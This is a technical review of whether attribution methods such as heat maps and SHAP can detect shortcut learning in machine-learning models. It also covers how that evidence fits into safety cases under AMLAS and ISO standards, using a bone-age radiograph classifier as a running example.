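Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each cue. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell, from an explanation alone, which kind of model had produced it. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 models of each kind is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

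With Integrated Gradients maps, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional scenes. On images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes with no link to it, the classifier still scored between 0.59 and 0.69 for flat shapes and at least 0.98 for three-dimensional scenes. People saw nothing unusual in such maps. The maps therefore contained information about the flaw that participants in the other study could not have been expected to find.

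An engineer could not easily use this information, because the classifier was trained on 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as flawed or sound. Someone who can produce 70 models with a particular shortcut already knows the shortcut. The classifier may also have detected a general trace of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut. The experiment does not test whether the classifier would detect models that rely on a different cue from the one in its training set.

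### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Attribution has a better record with some shortcuts that occurred naturally. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two highly accurate classifiers trained on a well-known public collection of 9,963 photographs. They drew maps with LRP, which divides each unit's score among its inputs. For horse pictures, the maps of one classifier, a neural network, marked the horse and rider, but those of the other, an older type of classifier, marked the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there that no one had noticed before.

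The researchers confirmed this with input tests. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". LRP can therefore provide a correct lead even though several versions of it do badly in randomization checks.

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a map for every image in a class, links the most similar maps, and splits the resulting network into clusters. A person then looks at a few images from each cluster. For the horse classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

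SpRAy also showed that the neural network used padding in photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Its software padded the photographs to make them square, usually with a plain strip of blue sky. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

These discoveries support the main argument for attribution in safety work, which is that a map can highlight a part of the image that the engineer would not have thought to edit. An input test checks only the features that someone has named, and nobody had named the tag or the padding.

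Published discoveries don't show how often the method works, because no one counts the shortcuts it missed. The horse tag was also an easy case because it was small, visible, always in a corner, and on enough images for a person to come across it. The researchers could also compare the map with that of a second model. If a cue is on a fifth of the images in a class, ten randomly chosen maps have an 89% chance of including at least one image with the cue. If it is on 1 image in 100, a 90% chance requires about 230 maps.

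### Clustering with rare groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They built eight small data sets of 1,000 images each. In four of them, a cue matched the class 98% of the time. In the other four, the cue appeared on half of the images in one class and 2% of those in the other. They also used a naturally biased set of microscope images of ovarian follicles. One of the eight sets contained smiling and unsmiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. Only ten unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in that group, but only 6 of them belonged there.

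The method worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background, but it found no usable groups when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. In four of the nine set-ups, the researchers could not get labels good enough to use. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

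SpRAy also grouped images by features that Delzer and Bender had not planted. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all the training images with the bar belonged to one class. In the hair images, the clusters often followed the colour of the background. The researchers did not test whether the models relied on either feature, so the clusters only suggest that the models might have. The black bar resembles the hospital tag, so an engineer would still want to know about it.

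Delzer and Bender then compared methods for correcting the flawed models. They measured the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and cue, so a model relying only on the cue would score about 50%. An explanation-based method did best in eight of the nine set-ups. On the faces with watermarks, for example, the best of these raised the average from 51.3% to 79.6%, while the better of the two conventional methods raised it to 57.5%.

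This result provides little evidence about attribution maps, because the most consistent winner, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, is much closer to an input test than to a heat map. It generates altered images that change the model's answer, and a judge decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the image goes into the training data with its original label. The judge was a model trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert, and Bender helped invent the method. In most set-ups, the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, which makes small differences between the methods unreliable.

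### An audio test with known shortcuts

Discovery is easier to assess when researchers know how many shortcuts there are to find. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the target, such as laughter with applause. To check whether each classifier relied on the second sound, they tested it on recordings with and without that sound. Performance fell significantly without it for four of the five pairs. The largest fall, from 0.85 to 0.58, was for liquids accompanied by a woman's speech. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs accompanied by clocks, had not learned the shortcut, so it served as a control.

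The method silences short segments of a recording to find the 10% that matter most to the classifier. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those segments, and a text model condenses the descriptions into a short list of recurring sounds. A sound stays on the list if at least three of the six models agree on it. None of the models was told which shortcut to look for.

The lists included three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds accompanied by wind, the list had bird chirping and a vague "continuous sound", but not wind. The clock did not appear on the control's list, and no planted shortcut appeared on the lists for the classifiers trained on clean recordings.

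The one unclear result also had the weakest evidence of reliance. A bird classifier trained without wind scored 0.08 higher on the windy recordings than on the others, so nearly half of the 0.18 drop may be due only to the windy recordings being easier.

This is the best evidence here that attribution can find a shortcut without a hint, although five pairs of sounds are a small sample. An engineer would still have to sort through the lists, which for one applause classifier included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers traced "explosion" to a misheard burst of applause, but 21 of the 30 recordings did have crowd-related labels. They regard such items as possible unplanted shortcuts, but did not test whether the classifier relied on them.

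### SHAP scores inside a language model

Some engineers might trust a map more if several methods agree on it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) examined this kind of agreement inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Instead of words, they scored internal patterns of activity that a separate program, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from one of the model's layers. They trained a small classifier to predict from these patterns whether a film review was positive, and used attribution methods to score how much each pattern contributed to the classifier's predictions. They then changed the patterns directly and measured how far GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

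For the nonlinear version of the classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based score agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. The size of a pattern's SHAP score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the size of its effect, and the sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, partly because they use much of the same arithmetic.

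The design made the task harder for attribution in two ways. The scores explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2, so a score could be correct for the classifier but wrong for GPT-2. Averaging the scores also made their signs less reliable. In a linear model, the sign of a pattern's average SHAP score depends on whether the pattern is stronger in the test sentences or in the background sentences. If both samples come from the same source, that difference is mostly chance. Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction better, though still weakly.

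The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scores separated the affected patterns from others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance, although GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many patterns slightly. The results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

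### Whether input tests are a fair standard

In most of these studies, researchers decide which models are flawed by changing the input or the model's internal activity and measuring the effect. Defenders of attribution can object that this is circular, because if the result of an input test counts as the truth, an input test can never be wrong and attribution can at best match it.

The objection fails against the claim that a model's output does not depend on the tag, because the counterfactual test measures that dependence directly and the attribution map only estimates it. The objection is also weak against the results for flawed models. Their spurious scores are above 0.85, so the tag overrides almost everything else in the picture, and the models rely on it by any reasonable definition.

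Some of the evidence of reliance also came from real, unedited examples. Bolaños and colleagues compared recordings with and without the second sound, and Delzer and Bender measured accuracy on real images from the rare groups. Attribution had mixed results against this evidence too, so its failures are not just a product of judging it against edited inputs.

The standard is less fair in deciding which models are sound. A model with a spurious score of 0.09 counted as sound, although adding the tag changed its answer on 9 of every 100 eligible images. It would fail the limit suggested earlier for the bone-age model, 1 radiograph in 200. If a map of such a model marks the tag, it may be correct rather than a false alarm. The researchers tested the sound models only for the three planted cues, so a map that marked another real shortcut, like the black bar on the tissue images, would have counted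 as an error.

Judging attributions by counterfactual tests can also be unfair when features are redundant. On the radiograph with two tags, a study that removed one tag at a time would count nonzero SHAP scores as mistakes because of its choice of test, even though the model does depend on the tags.

Input tests are not enough to establish how a model reached a particular prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied a common way of grading attribution maps, which starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the pixels in order of their scores, and records how quickly the original prediction returns. They optimised maps directly for this test and got the highest grades of any method. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the original image. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their grade, so the restored pixels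 were producing the same answer largely through other channels.

Such a map would mislead an engineer who wants to know why the model misjudged one child's radiograph, even though the pixels it highlights do control the output. If the tag changes the diagnosis by any route inside the model, that is a reason to reject the claim about the tag.

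## What evidence an assurance argument should accept

An engineer who has tested the bone-age model still has to convince someone outside the project, such as a hospital's safety officer or an independent certifier. These assessors compare the assurance case with published standards and guidance, little of which explains how to show that a model does not depend on a particular feature. Researchers have therefore had to interpret these documents, and they disagree about how much feature scores and heat maps can contribute to an assurance case.

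### What the standards require

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. AMLAS is guidance only, and it supplies argument patterns, which are standard arguments that developers fill in for their own system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car system that brakes for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence.

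According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A developer who follows AMLAS would therefore have to express the claim about the tag as a robustness requirement, such as "adding or removing the tag does not change the predicted class", which a counterfactual input test checks directly.

Carmakers work with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards from system malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situations, which is called a functional insufficiency. Reliance on a hospital tag would be a functional insufficiency, because no part has failed. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024)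 reports that ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions use relevant data and not artefacts. This recommendation is close to the claim about the tag. Developers can make the analysis a pass/fail criterion, but they still have to decide what result would count as a pass.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It covers only systems in series-production road vehicles, so it does not apply to X-ray software, although its reasoning carries over. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

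*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) highlights an account of how AI errors arise, in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency and causes an error that can spread through the rest of the system. In the bone-age example, the triggering condition would be a child's visit to a hospital that prints no tags. The insufficiency would be the model's reliance on the tag, and the error would be a wrong age class, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

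To claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, a developer must satisfy the normative parts about explanations, while the informative parts only offer guidance.

| Content | Place | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis has to identify AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies | Clauses 13.3.1–13.3.3 | Normative, according to Priyadershi and colleagues |
| Counterfactual analysis; causal Bayesian networks | Clauses 9.5.4 and 13.4.3 | Listed as techniques |
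| Explainability as a safety-related property | Annex D | Informative |
| "Verifying feature selection"; "Attention or saliency maps" | Annex G, in ISO's draft of August 2024 | Informative |

Only the first row contains an obligation for developers, and it specifies a result, not a method. A heat map is therefore neither required for conformity nor enough to establish it.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, safety requirements should also change as experience accumulates. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends deriving them from sources that include safety analyses and insufficiencies that developers discover during operation. If radiographers notice after release that the model behaves oddly on tagged images, this should lead to a new requirement and a new test.

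A separate ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025) already classes ablation, which means removing something and measuring the effect, as empirical analysis. It puts methods that interpret a finished model's predictions under a different heading.

### Judging a method by the form of its output

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA turned AMLAS and the three ISO documents into 19 criteria for explanation methods. For each criterion, they asked whether a method's output could contain the required evidence, however well someone implements the method. For example, the criterion based on the cause-and-effect chain requires the output to contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. Any implementation of SHAP fails this criterion because its output is a ranked list of features, with no directed links between them.

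They scored six kinds of method: structural causal models, causal tracing, SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations, and the written reasons that some driving models produce along with their decisions. A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect, and causal tracing is a related technique. Counterfactual explanations search for a small change that flips a decision.

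| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The criteria belong to seven stages of a system's life. The researchers gave each method two points for satisfying a criterion and one for partly satisfying it. At each stage, they subtracted the best non-causal method's score from the best causal method's score and divided by the maximum possible score. At hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanations, scored 3, so the gap is 62.5%. They called causal methods necessary wherever the gap was at least 30%.

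| Stage | Criteria | Gap in favour of causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | below 0 (written reasons score higher) |
| Model verification | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring in use | 3 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Causal methods are necessary at three stages, and would still be necessary if any single score dropped by one step. SHAP is acceptable evidence for safety requirements and verification, but Grad-CAM is acceptable only for verification.

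The researchers acknowledge that the three results depend on how they read the standards. Where a standard asks for causal evidence, they take this to mean evidence about the effects of interventions. An engineer might take it to mean only a well-reasoned account of how something went wrong, which would favour causal methods less. All three criteria for data management depend on interpretation. One assumes that identifying a data set's insufficiencies includes finding which triggering conditions it under-represents, and the researchers formulated the other two from clauses that do not state them outright.

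Another weakness of the hazard identification result is that three of its four criteria cite ISO/PAS 8800. That document's introduction places hazard analysis outside its scope and leaves it to vehicle-level work under other standards. The cited clauses cover safety analysis of the AI system itself, which is a related but separate task.

The researchers also scored the methods themselves, rather than using outside raters, whom they plan to ask to repeat the scoring. Their theoretical objection to SHAP is that it measures only association, which fits conditional SHAP much better than interventional SHAP. The point about missing arrows applies to both versions.

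Judging evidence by its form is still a useful first filter. It rules out a heat map as evidence that the tag changes the predicted class on fewer than 1 radiograph in 200, because a heat map does not show how often the class changes. But the filter cannot detect wrong content. Priyadershi and colleagues point out that a causal model whose arrows all point the wrong way would satisfy the first criterion.

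Their list of methods leaves out the counterfactual input test. One could score it on the four criteria for hazard identification as follows:

| Criterion | What an input test provides | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Directed chain from cause to hazard | One link, from the changed feature to the output | 1 |
| Size of the effect | A measured effect | 2 |
| Control of confounding | Everything except the feature stays the same, if the edit is clean | 2 |
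| List of triggering conditions | Only the conditions that someone tested | 1 |

The total is 6 out of 8, which is 25% below the structural causal model and within the 30% threshold. This conclusion depends on the last row's score, which is debatable, because giving that row no points would raise the gap to 37.5%. Still, the result suggests that much of what this stage needs is evidence from interventions, which does not require a fitted causal diagram.

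### Seven disturbances to a driving model

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on a driving model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path with short written reasons. They altered 1,996 real driving clips with seven disturbances at several strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. Including the originals, this gave 79,840 test cases, an average of 40 per clip. They measured how far the planned path moved.

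The simplest analysis compared the clean clips with the disturbed ones. It found an effect for all seven disturbances.

The researchers also used standard algorithms to infer a structural causal model from the table of results. In this model, only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) had a route to the path. Relaxing the statistical threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 added fog. Motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor were still missing at 0.10, although the simple comparison showed that they had effects. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's statistical test, which performed poorly on smaller effects and on columns that were at least 92% zeros. The two analyses also measured slightly different things, since the causal model estimated the effect of raising a disturbance from its lowest to its highest strength.

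SHAP's results were mixed on silent failures, where the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasons did not change. In 52.9% of the silent failures matched for this comparison, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random ranking would do the same. In one case, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind features such as the shape of the path. The causal model did no better at locating the cause, because it identified a downstream symptom instead.

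This is weak evidence about SHAP itself, because SHAP may have correctly described a poor model. The scores explained a separate statistical model that the researchers had trained to predict how far the path would move, and it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new clips.

The simple comparison is stronger evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest when they call it correlational and propose using it for screening. It is a counterfactual input test, because the researchers ran the same clips with and without disturbances that they applied themselves. Nothing else differed systematically between the two groups, so the average difference is the effect of the disturbance on the planned path. The comparison did better than the causal model partly because the algorithm had to infer from a table what the design of the experiment already guaranteed.

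The result comes from one driving model and supports simple input tests for conditions that someone has already named. It does not show that artificial fog affects the model as real fog does, and the tests would not reveal an eighth disturbance that nobody thought to add. Incident investigators have to start from a bad path and work out what caused it, which input tests were not designed to do. A model that the researchers trained for this task was right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time, so investigators would need better tools than any in this study.

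### Feature scores in clinical safety cases

Two proposals from healthcare give feature scores a larger role. Jia and colleagues built an assurance argument for a neural network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. In one branch, they claim that the network's predictions follow valid clinical associations. To support this, they averaged DeepLIFT scores over the data set, ranked the features, and compared the ranking with the medical literature and clinicians' judgement. The top features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's mode, which doctors also consider.

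The near-zero scores for ethnicity, gender and age do not establish Jia and colleagues' conclusion that these features have little influence on the decision. The researchers used the lowest value of each feature in the data as its baseline, and DeepLIFT gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline. If the records code gender as 0 or 1, every patient with a 0 scores exactly zero for gender, however heavily the network uses it. If the average keeps the signs of the scores, positive and negative scores for other patients could also cancel.

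The counterfactual explanations could not reveal reliance on gender either. They came from a search for changes to one patient's record that would flip the prediction, and the search held age and gender fixed because a patient cannot change them. Changing the recorded gender in every record and rerunning the network would have tested for this reliance directly.

Jia and colleagues used the same search as evidence that the prediction was robust. The network gave this patient a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, and every example that flipped the prediction changed at least five entries. But the three examples the search returned do not rule out a smaller change that would also flip it. All three changed the same three entries (an air pressure setting, the ventilator mode and the result of a breathing test), and changing only those might have been enough.

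They mark the robustness branch as incomplete because it covers one patient, and they say that the evidence as a whole would not justify using the network on patients. They include feature scores on the grounds that clinicians can judge whether a model's most important factors make medical sense, even when no one can write down the correct rules. That is a fair reason to show clinicians the top of the ranking, where an odd entry would prompt questions. The bottom of the ranking is much less informative, because a model can depend strongly on a feature with a low score.

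England's health service already requires a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and what controls it. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding outputs from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps to both documents at five checkpoints, from hazard identification to monitoring after release.

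The proposal is ambiguous about how strong this evidence is, because it calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" but also describes them as core safety evidence. The difference matters in a simulated example of a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. SHAP scores suggested that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, so the developers recorded this as a hazard, added data and retrained. The new SHAP scores looked more balanced and went into the safety case as evidence that the retrained model was sound.

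The first use of SHAP is reasonable because a false alarm would lead only to some extra testing. The second is risky because, if the scores are wrong, the hazard log will list a control that does not work. Gigiu's second checkpoint also allows sensitivity and counterfactual checks to verify a remedy, and those checks would be the right evidence here. An engineer could change the recorded age by a realistic amount and compare the model's response before and after retraining.

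Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the framework in a working hospital. It recommends reporting how stable explanations are from one run to the next. Checking stability helps detect sloppy computation, but a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Who checks whether the evidence is correct

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024 about using explanation methods in certification. Some expected these methods to play a minor role, because they are not robust or complete enough or because performance thresholds already suffice. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully to find faults, wanted them in certification as one small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property). Most agreed that explanations help developers find biases and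 errors, but they were much more sceptical that explanations could assure safety.

Two interviewees raised a problem that applies to any kind of evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form a standard requires, but they assume it is correct and have no process for testing that. This usually works for conventional products, because a false test report requires dishonesty or an obvious mistake. But an explanation method can produce a false account of a model even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

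This makes the filter of Priyadershi and colleagues less protective than it looks. If certifiers check only form, a developer could satisfy them with a causal diagram whose arrows are wrong. Assessors would also need to check content, which is easier for an input test than for a heat map. They can look at the test's pairs of images, edit more images and run the model again, whereas checking a heat map requires understanding the attribution method, its baseline and its known failures.

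Another interviewee noted that software testers usually assume that a result for one input holds for all similar inputs. With trained models, it is hard to say which inputs are similar enough. Input tests depend on a version of this assumption. Drawing radiographs at random from the stated set reduces the problem, because the engineer can estimate a rate for the whole set without knowing which images the model treats alike.

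An assurance argument also depends on the people who interpret its evidence. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system too much if developers overstate the rigour of their account of its behaviour. They also note that explanation methods describe a model's behaviour but do not justify it. Even a perfect description of how the bone-age model uses the tag would not settle whether it should. Someone has to decide that the tag is irrelevant, record the reason and answer for the decision.

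### An argument about the hospital tag

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument in a safety case as the rule that connects a claim to its evidence. For the bone-age model, the top claim could be:

*On left-hand radiographs from the scanners now in use at hospitals A and B, adding or removing printed tags changes the predicted age class on fewer than 1 image in 200.*

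The rule is that if editing only the tags rarely changes the class on a random sample of these radiographs, the class rarely depends on the tags across the whole set. Six narrower claims must hold for the rule to apply and its conclusion to matter in practice.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer has found every kind of tag | A survey of stored images from each scanner; printer settings; questions to technicians | A stamp or label in a place that is not on the list |
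| 2. The edits change the tag and nothing else | Placebo edits; comparison with real untagged images; a test on a model known to rely on the tag | The edits barely affect that model, or placebo edits change as many predictions |
| 3. Tags rarely change the predicted class | 3,000 removals and 3,000 additions on randomly chosen images | More than 8 changed classes in either test |
| 4. No group of children is much worse off | Separate counts by age and growth disorder | Changes that cluster in one group |
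| 5. No other feature hides the effect | Removing all tags together; log odds; tests on blurred images | Large changes in log odds, or effects that appear only under joint edits |
| 6. The tested model is the one in use | A digital fingerprint of the weights; software versions; a list of scanners | Retraining, a software update or a new scanner |

It is important to run the test for sub-claim 2 on a model known to rely on the tag, because the engineer hopes to find no effect. If her painted patch left a faint outline that the network could still detect, the predictions would stay the same and the model would seem to ignore the tag. She can check for this by training a second model on radiographs in which the tag always accompanies one age class. If pasting in a printed tag changes that model's answers, it relies on the tag, and painting the tag out should change them too. If painting it out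 does not change them, a result of "no effect" on the real model is not evidence that it ignores the tag.

The sample size for sub-claim 3 matters to the developer as well as the assessor. With 1,000 images, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5% only if at most one class changes. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, would still fail such a test by chance about 26% of the time, and would pass both the removal test and the addition test only about 54% of the time. With 3,000 images, up to eight changes are acceptable, and the same model would fail less than 1% of the time. Editing a printed tag takes little effort, so there is little reason to use the smaller sample.

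Sub-claim 4 needs more images than its place in the table suggests. If a sample contains 100 children with a rare growth disorder and the model's prediction changes for none of them, the engineer can only say that the true rate for this group is below about 3%. Reaching the 0.5% limit would take about 600 such children with no changes, and a hospital may not have that many. In that case, she should either collect more images elsewhere or state the weaker limit for this group so that doctors know about it.

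Sub-claim 6 is the one that ordinary maintenance invalidates. Gigiu recommends keeping explanations under version control and linking them to the exact model and data that produced them, and the same practice would suit input tests. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that outside suppliers update without notice. An engineer using such a model needs either a contract that requires notice of updates or a test that runs automatically at regular intervals.

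An example argument in ISO's August 2024 draft has separate justifications for assumptions, inferences and evidence, which helps an assessor find the weak points. In the radiograph test, one assumption is that the list of tags is complete, one inference extends the result from a random sample to all radiographs in the stated set, and the counts of changed classifications are evidence. An assessor who examines only the counts would miss a forgotten tag or a sample drawn from one scanner.

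If sub-claim 3 fails, the developer does not have to retrain the model. The software could blank out the tag's area on every image before the model receives it. The tag could then have no effect, and the argument would rest on the simpler claim that the software always covers the whole tag. Blanking does not help with cues that cover the entire image, such as scanner noise.

None of this evidence supports the broader claim that the model relies on no irrelevant features. To argue for that claim, the engineer can only list the features she tested and explain how she looked for others.

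### What a heat map can contribute

Heat maps are most useful in that search. A map may highlight a stamp that the survey missed, or a strip of padding that nobody thought of as a feature. The engineer can enter either in the hazard log as a suspicion and then test it. If the map is wrong, she loses only the time the test takes. Clustering the maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they found the tag on horse pictures, lets her examine many images at once.

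A map can also confirm that the method detects a suspected cue and show where the cue lies. If she already suspects the tag, maps from a range of images can show whether the highlighted area stops at the printed letters or includes the border around them, which helps her decide how much to paint out. A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it, because the maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study also highlighted the tag for models that hardly used it.

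An assurance argument should not accept a heat map as evidence for sub-claim 3. A dark corner on the map does not show that the model ignores the tag, because a feature can score zero even when the output depends on it. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies this for SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

A dark corner still gives some weak evidence that the model does not rely on the tag if the same method marks the tag on models that do. The engineer could measure how often it does so by training several models with and without the shortcut. But she would need input tests to establish which of these models rely on the tag, and she could get a direct answer by running the same tests on the real model.

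Developers can alter a model's attributions without changing its predictions, so an assessor should be especially wary of attribution maps that the developer supplies. Developers can also abuse input tests, for example by testing many sets of images and reporting only the best one. Assessors can guard against this by choosing the radiographs, making the edits and running the model themselves. They need only a working copy of the software that the hospital will use, not access to the weights or training data.
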